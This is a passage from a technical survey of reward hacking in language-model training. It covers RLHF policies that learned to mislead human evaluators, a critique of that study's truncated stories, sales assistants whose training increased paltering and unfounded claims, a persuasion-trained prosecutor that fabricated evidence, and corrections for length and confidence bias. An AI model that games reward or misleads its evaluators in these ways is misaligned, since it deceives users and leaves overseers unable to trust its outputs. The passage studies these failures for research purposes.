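The trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the untrained policy's wrong programs usually failed the first. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but only the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests. The trained policy also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, and it avoided the out-of-range errors that evaluators tend to look for first.

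Much of the programming result can be explained without persuasion. The policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and evaluators also relied on simple tests, so a policy that had learned to pass such tests would also get past the evaluators. The less readable code is harder to explain this way.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this work and instead found serious problems in its code. They published their findings in December 2025 as *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*

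They first repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Before any reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

Missing information appeared to be the cause. The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the full ones and judged that 86% to 88% of the cut versions no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, without any of the story.

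The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could not tell whether the guess was right. The only reliable way to raise the reward was to write an argument that looked better. Readers of the original paper could not have known this, because a table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy, although the policy received the beginning of each story.

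### What happened when the story was restored

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy answered first and then justified its answer. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story.

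| Version | Story | Model and order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 2, answer first | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly |
| New model and prompts only | Cut and absent, as before | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy stayed near chance |
| All changes | Full story for both | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward |

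The difference between the last two rows is strong evidence that access to the story matters. When the story was available, the policy earned more reward by being right. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues included the source passages in the input to their factuality reward model, the policy's answers became more factual.

The middle row, however, does not fit the critics' conclusion that the missing information alone caused the reward hacking in the original. Accuracy no longer fell in that run even though the information was still missing, so the new model or the new prompts must have made some difference. The critics did not test those two changes separately.

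They also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that correctness barely changed while people approved more wrong answers. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to write more convincing arguments, and testing for this would require human evaluators.

The new prompts further complicate the comparison. They included a warning that a checker would mark any quotation that did not match the story, so invented quotations became easy for the reward model to detect. They also included an instruction to use a "scholarly yet assertive tone", so the rerun cannot show whether training on this reward makes a policy sound more confident.

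Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the training with the task-specific reward. They think the task-specific reward has the same flaw, because its reward model did not receive the story either. For programming, they checked the data but ran no new training. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's 384-token input limit, and its programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code. They doubt that this explains most of the effect on evaluators.

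The critics also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary training on annotators' judgements, and that its numbers are probably too high.

### A bug or a realistic limitation?

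Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design. In practice, evaluators rarely have time to check long sources, and the human judges whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model also had limited information. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, although the largest AI companies probably have the resources to avoid it. They still regard the deception as unintended, because they neither prompted the model to deceive nor designed a reward for deception.

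The critics answer that the earlier judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. They also point out that the paper never mentions the missing stories and presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model but less so for the policy. Developers do train reward models on judgements by people who could not check the facts, but they have little reason to train a policy on questions about a text it mostly cannot read. If a policy cannot find the right answer, trying to find it does not increase its reward, so this setup probably produced a larger effect than ordinary training would.

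Evaluators who could read the story approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies, and that finding holds regardless of why those policies learned to write that way. However, the QuALITY result now applies mainly to training in which the scorer cannot see the evidence, and most strongly when the policy cannot see it either.

Many correctness heads are in that position. When the facts are in neither the prompt nor the backbone, a head has no more information than the reward model had without the story. If the policy also lacks the information, it closely resembles the policies in this experiment. The task-specific reward is the best available model of this situation, but no one has independently replicated its effect on evaluators.

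### A shopping assistant that knows more than its customer

A second group found a similar effect with a different task. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth. They tested models from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

In the main experiment, the model is a sales assistant. The customer sees the prices of three products and asks for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Only the assistant can see the list of features. The researchers varied whether this list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or gave no information about it. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

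| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, the assistant had grounds for 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterward. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way.

Liang and colleagues also measured whether the model's claims still followed its own estimate of the truth. They took the probability $p$ that the model assigned to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and compared it with whether the model asserted the statement ($y = 1$) or denied it ($y = 0$). Their Bullshit Index is

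$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\,r(p, y)\,|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the model's estimates perfectly, or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that the claims have no linear relation to the estimates. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as stopped reporting them, much as Bottman and Oblomkov found in one of their logic tasks. This conclusion depends, though, on the multiple-choice probabilities being a fair measure of what the model would otherwise have reported.

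The scorer in *RLHS* also lacked the evidence it needed. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and chose the better of two conversations before receiving any information about whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Its choices reflected overall satisfaction, not a correctness score. During training, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. *RLHS* scored this value as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

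They then repeated the training with one change, letting the simulated customer learn the outcome before giving feedback. This time, satisfaction and the value of the purchases rose together. In a study with real participants, this version also scored higher on both measures than the one trained on immediate feedback. Like the result with the restored stories, this suggests that much of the incentive to mislead goes away once the evaluator can see whether a claim was true.

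### Misleading answers can also be hedged

Besides becoming more assertive, the trained assistant used more misleading language. Liang and colleagues used a language model to look for four kinds in the shopping conversations, and all four became more common: unverified claims (up by 55.6 points), empty rhetoric (39.8), vague qualifiers (26.8), and paltering (57.8). Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks.

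In one conversation, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant's information does not give the screen type for two of the three models. Before training, the assistant tells the customer this. After training, it says that those two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. The second answer is more misleading even though it is hedged, so a correctness head that merely stopped rewarding confident wording would not catch it.

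These four measures are less reliable than the table of claims. When people labelled the same kinds of text, they agreed barely more often than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model judge matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, and always when at least 80% of people agreed. It can apparently recognise clear cases, but many are unclear. The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping task, at roughly 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant.

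### How closely people examine their own judgements

A policy can mislead evaluators more easily if they do not hold firm views. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences by secretly swapping the answers they had said they preferred, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The study involved no policy trained to earn their approval, so it shows only that people may hold such preferences weakly, not that training exploits this.

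Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but this hardly changed how often the models picked the preferred answer of a pair, which is the usual test of a reward model. A developer relying on that test could miss serious damage to the labels. These were preference labels, and correctness ratings may be more stable where annotators can look up the facts.

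### Models that are trained or told to persuade

Other experiments make persuasion the goal, so they help show what models can do when they try to persuade, but they cannot show that persuasion emerges as a side effect of training for correctness. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and earns reward for moving a juror towards conviction. Training made it use more misleading strategies, including fabricated evidence, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models and humans try to influence people taking a quiz, and the most successful human persuaders receive cash bonuses.

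The difference also affects whether developers can detect the problem. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers with a classifier that reads a model's hidden states. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, it separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.3%. On the policies from their own experiment, it did little better than guessing. Those policies may not have represented their wrong answers as wrong. That would be unsurprising on QuALITY, where they usually had too little of the story to determine the correct answer.

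## Do separate heads and bias corrections solve the problem?

The argument that a policy cannot easily exploit several scores at once has its best support so far in SMORM, the July 2025 reward model in which Zhang and colleagues combined a Bradley-Terry head with five attribute heads, including one for correctness. ArmoRM fits its heads to frozen features, whereas SMORM trains the backbone and both kinds of head together:

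$$\min_{\theta,\, w_S,\, W_M} -\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f_\theta(x,y_c)-f_\theta(x,y_r))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\|W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\big\|_2^2$$

The vector $w_S$ is the overall head, and the columns of $W_M$ are the attribute heads. Both loss terms adjust the backbone, so it has to keep features that predict the attribute ratings even where overall preferences don't require them. The preference pairs $D_S$ and the rated answers $D_M$ can come from different sources, which helps because preference pairs are much easier to collect than rated answers. After training, a developer can score answers with the overall head alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute heads (SMORM-L) or an average of the two (SMORM-M).

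Zhang and colleagues also prove a link between the two kinds of score. If $r_s$ is the overall score and $r_m$ is the mean of the attribute scores, then

$$r_m(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The constant $c$ reflects how strongly the attribute ratings rise with overall preference, and the proof assumes that this relationship is not negative on balance. The constant $\varepsilon$ allows for the part of the attribute scores that is unrelated to the overall score. If $c$ were 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ were 1, an answer with an overall score of 4 would have a mean attribute score of at least 1, and an answer with an overall score of 6 would have at least 2. A policy trained on the overall head alone should therefore do reasonably well on the attributes too.

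The theorem guarantees less about correctness than this suggests. It gives a lower bound on the mean of five attributes, two of which are complexity and verbosity. One extra point for each of those two would raise the mean by 0.4 with no change in correctness. Both sides of the inequality are also outputs of the same model, so the theorem does not show that either is accurate.

### Best-of-n and PPO on unfamiliar prompts

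To test SMORM against reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one set of prompts and used them on prompts from another source. They used Gemma-2B, a small language model, as both the policy and the reward models' backbone. They ran best-of-n with up to 405 samples, and PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their gold reward model then scored the results.

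| Reward used for selection or training | Gold score in best-of-n | Gold score in PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (adds a text-generation objective) | Fell as selection grew stronger | Rose |
| ODIN (separate head for length) | Rose modestly | Fell |
| Single-score and attribute models trained apart, then combined | Rose, but less than with an ordinary single-score model | Rose steadily |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose well above the rest | Rose well above the rest |

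Combining two independently trained models worked poorly in best-of-n because the attribute model was weak. SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, so most of the benefit seems to come from how training on attribute ratings changes the backbone rather than from using the attribute scores afterward. SMORM's advantage may matter less for larger models. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the ordinary single-score reward model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still had higher gold scores.

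The gold reward model was trained on preferences from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the policy's prompts. If the people and models that produced those preferences tended to choose confident answers, the gold score would rise as the policy's answers became more confident. SMORM's results are therefore good evidence that its policies satisfied a second preference model, but weaker evidence that their answers became more correct.

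Two further checks have similar problems. In the first, GPT-4o compared answers from a policy trained with SMORM-F and a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. It preferred the SMORM-F policy's answers in 75.7% of comparisons and the other policy's in 23.8%, but it had been told to rate level of detail as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the second, Zhang and colleagues scored each policy's answers on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Training with the ordinary reward model raised only the complexity and verbosity scores, while training with SMORM-F raised all five, including correctness. However, these scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with the reward that the policy had learned to maximise. Fact-checking a few hundred answers would have settled whether correctness had improved.

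### How a shared backbone can pass on a bias

The proof of SMORM's theorem also shows how a bias could spread. It splits the output of each attribute head $i$ into a multiple of the overall score and a remainder:

$$r_i = \beta_i\, r_s + e_i$$

Suppose $\beta_i$ is 0.5 for correctness and the overall score includes a bonus of $0.6a$ for assertiveness because people preferred assertive answers. The first term then adds $0.3a$ to the correctness score. The remainder can cancel this bonus if the correctness ratings don't reward assertiveness and the backbone's features separate tone from truth. Otherwise, some of the bonus stays.

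The shared backbone also accounts for much of SMORM's appeal. With Mistral-7B, adding preference pairs to the training raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9, using the same attribute ratings. The preference data evidently changed the backbone in a way that helped the attribute heads. Biases in people's preferences can reach the attribute heads in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any head responds to tone.

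### ArmoRM's correction for verbosity

Developers can also try to remove a known bias from each score, as ArmoRM's correction does:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \text{Corr}_D(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbosity}}) = 0$$

Here $D$ stands for UltraFeedback's answers. Each attribute has its own $\lambda_i$, so this correction acts on the correctness score itself. Wang and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. The verbosity score predicts how verbose a person would find the answer and is not a word count.

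A correction like this can go wrong when a second bias goes along with the first. Suppose an attribute score is

$$r = t + 0.5L + 0.5C$$

where truth $t$, length $L$ and confidence $C$ each have a variance of 1. In the reference data, length and confidence have a correlation of 0.4, and truth is independent of both. The covariance of the score with length is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, so $\lambda$ must be 0.7 and the corrected score is

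$$r' = t - 0.2L + 0.5C$$

If all three quantities are normally distributed, Spearman correlation gives the same $\lambda$. Only 0.5 of the 0.7 was due to length itself. The other 0.2 was due to confidence, but the correction attributed it to length because longer answers tended to be more confident. The new score is uncorrelated with length in the reference data, yet a policy can raise it by writing shorter, more confident answers.

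The damage depends on how length and confidence correlate in the policy's answers. The table shows the average gain from best-of-16 selection, assuming truth, length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 among the 16 answers.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the policy's answers | Score | Truth | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, as in the reference data | Original | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
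| 0.4, as in the reference data | Corrected | 1.61 | 0 | 0.68 |
| −0.4 | Original | 1.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| −0.4 | Corrected | 1.51 | −0.60 | 0.88 |

The correction works for a policy that resembles the reference data. Truth rises more than without it, length stops rising, and confidence also rises less. But if a policy's longer answers are less confident, the correction nearly doubles the gain in confidence and slightly reduces the gain in truth. A policy could easily behave this way, since hedges add words.

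A regression on both length and confidence would give each its correct weight of 0.5, and subtracting both would leave only $t$. But the developer would first have to suspect that confidence affects the score, and would then need a way to measure it.

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on RewardBench. They did not compare it with a version without the correction or use it to train a policy. The *reward-lens* results for length and confidence fit the worked example, but they come from only five pairs of answers.

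RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the better and worse answers, gives some indication of how much preference for detail remains. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Reward model | Better answer is more detailed | Same style | Worse answer is more detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (attribute heads) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| ArmoRM (attribute heads) | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
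| Skywork-Reward 8B (single score) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |

If style had no effect, the accuracies in each row would be about equal. ArmoRM's accuracy falls by 32 points from the first column to the last, reaching chance level despite the verbosity correction. For the seven models that Zhang and colleagues class as single-score, accuracy falls by 31 to 46 points. Attribute heads may therefore reduce the effect of style somewhat, though these models also differ in size and training data.

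Bias corrections can also go too far. HelpSteer's correctness scale also covers completeness, so removing all correlation with verbosity would take away some of the credit an answer earns by including a required fact.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what happens to a policy when developers correct its reward for length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a recent single-score reward model from the Skywork family, and subtracted a penalty from its score:

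$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They ran four random seeds at each of three penalties. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the largest one, $\lambda = 8$.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
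| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-text answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and neither did the policy's tendency to give in to a user who disagrees. Training without the penalty did not change the original model's confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the policy could no longer gain from length, so training pushed it towards stated confidence, which the reward model also scored highly. Penalising length also discourages hedging, so answers sound more confident.

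The experiment clearly shows that the penalty did harm, but it is weaker evidence that the policy exchanged one bias for another. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. A policy under pressure to be brief may write out less reasoning before it answers, which could lower accuracy even if confidence earned no reward. Multiple-choice questions might not reveal the problem because a correct answer takes only one letter. Scoring confident and hedged answers of equal length with the same reward model would show whether confidence was earning reward. The experiment did not include a correctness head, and it measured the confidence the policy stated, not the general firmness of its wording.

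### What a correction can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the policy shifted on any spurious cue other than the one the developer wanted to remove.

| True quality | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue shifts |
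|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add another label for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. A length correction fitted to human preferences might succeed where one fitted to a model's preferences fails, because length correlates with different things in the two datasets.

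By this classification, the GRPO run is a harmful substitution. In the best-of-16 example, the correction is a contaminated success for one policy and a harmful substitution for the other, even though both policies have the same score and reference data.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

That example contains the main idea of a proof by Lamparth and colleagues. They define a reward as the sum of three features, which we can call length, confidence and truth. The three are uncorrelated on the test set. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus truth. Four developers then use this corrected reward on four different starting policies.

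With the usual penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the best policy shifts each feature in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the other two features by

$$\Delta C = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta t = -\frac{\rho_{Lt}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{Lt}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with truth in the starting policy's answers. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases look like this:

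| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{Lt}$ | Change in confidence | Change in truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set and both versions of the reward are the same in all four cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the test set includes perfect labels for truth. Testing more questions or more kinds of bias would not help, because the missing information is about the policy.

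In the third row, confidence falls, so the policy has become less biased on both cues. This counts as a "substitution" only in a loose sense, because the definition includes a shift in either direction. The proof holds anyway, because a negative $\rho_{LC}$ would make confidence rise and the test scores would still be identical.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge an exception to this result. If the test answers come from the starting policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

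Their more modest positive result is that developers can look up the outcome in the table of classes if they measure true quality and every spurious cue in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions. For correctness, developers can measure quality using questions with gold labels. But their list of cues will always be incomplete, so they can claim at most that no listed cue took over.

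### Published corrections and benchmark design

Lamparth and colleagues checked whether this problem affects real corrections by re-testing a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But these correlations pool answers to different prompts, while best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval after the correction, and three of them had a larger bias than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

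ArmoRM's correction is open to the same criticism, because its $\lambda_i$ also comes from a correlation across different prompts.

The group then surveyed 30 published corrections. Five showed a fall in true quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the group's own re-tests, which included a method that some of its members had developed. Another 12 improved a policy's quality, but their evaluations did not track a stated list of other cues. Evaluations of the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality, and none of the 30 corrections was tested for whether the trained policy became more confident. Most of these corrections may well work, but their published evidence cannot rule out a shift to another cue.

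The proof also covers the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench, because both use fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but PPO behaves as if the developer had doubled $\beta$.

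They recommend that a benchmark use each reward model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two starting policies, and report the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. If quality falls, developers should try applying only part of the correction. An improvement at half strength would mean that the full correction went too far. If no partial correction helps, the cue probably carried real information, as length does when correctness includes completeness.

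Cues can be linked in ways that are hard to guess. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people asking whether they had behaved badly, and the answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage models to side with the person, although it did not in the GRPO runs.

### Separating or rebalancing the training data

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to separate length from quality by training two heads. One tracks length and the other predicts preferences without it, and the developer discards the length head before training a policy. This is close to the method that reduced the preference for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. But ODIN's quality head produces a single overall score, and in SMORM's tests the gold score fell during PPO with ODIN. Zhang and colleagues conclude that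 correcting for length alone is not enough. Their comparison used a 2-billion-parameter model and a gold standard they chose, and it did not include tone.

Rewriting the training answers addresses the bias more directly. CROME, a 2025 method by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, uses a language model to create pairs of answers for training the reward model. Some pairs differ in a quality that should matter, such as factuality, and the reward model learns to prefer the better answer. Others differ mainly in things that should not matter, and it learns to treat them as tied. For the penicillin question, it would learn to score a firm and a hedged version of the Pasteur answer equally, and to prefer an answer that replaces Pasteur with Fleming.

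CROME learns from pairs, not from attribute ratings. Discussing an earlier method of this type, Zhang and colleagues object that it is unclear how to adapt such rewrites to fine-grained ratings. Style edits seem simple to adapt because the rewritten answer can keep the original's correctness rating. Factual edits are harder because someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a new error. The rewriter can also change more than it should, as GPT-4o did when it corrected typos in film reviews. A tie label would then teach the reward model to ignore a real difference.

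A developer can also reweight the answers instead of changing them. Suppose 40 of 50 confident answers and 25 of 50 hedged answers are correct. Counting each of the 10 wrong confident answers four times makes half of each group correct by weight, so tone no longer predicts correctness. A head that cannot check the claims then gains no accuracy by scoring confident answers higher.

Those 10 answers now carry 31% of the total weight, so a few labeling errors among them could do a lot of damage. Reweighting cannot help if the dataset contains no confident wrong answers. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (September 2026), applies this general approach to biased reward models. It uses susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data. This could help where developers do not know which examples teach the bias. The policy-level tests that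 Lamparth and colleagues recommend are just as necessary here, because balancing the data on one cue may leave another unbalanced.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of removing confidence from the reward, developers can reward a policy for stating the right amount of it. Suppose the policy gives an answer and a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, and a gold label $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The Brier penalty is the squared difference, $(s-z)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected penalty is

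$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $s$, so the policy minimizes its expected penalty by setting $s = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. The corrected reward calculation in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* does not reward setting $s = p$ in this way because it is linear in stated confidence.

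The penalty needs a reward for being right alongside it. On its own, it would be zero for a policy that answered "Louis Pasteur" and stated 0% confidence. Suppose the policy earns a point for a correct answer and then loses the Brier penalty. When it states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the policy gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability accurately.

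Both results depend on gold labels. If a correctness head supplies a score $h$ in place of $z$, the penalty becomes $(s-h)^2$ and the best report is $h$. With the head that scores confident answers at 0.8 when only 65% of them are right, the policy would learn to state 80% confidence in those answers, reproducing the head's error.

The derivation also covers only the stated confidence number, not the wording of the answer. A policy could write "Louis Pasteur definitely discovered penicillin" and then state 10% confidence, with almost no penalty. To cover tone as well, a developer would need to use a model to estimate how confident the wording sounds and apply the penalty to that estimate. In long answers, each claim would need its own correctness label, which claim-checking rewards can provide where evidence is available.
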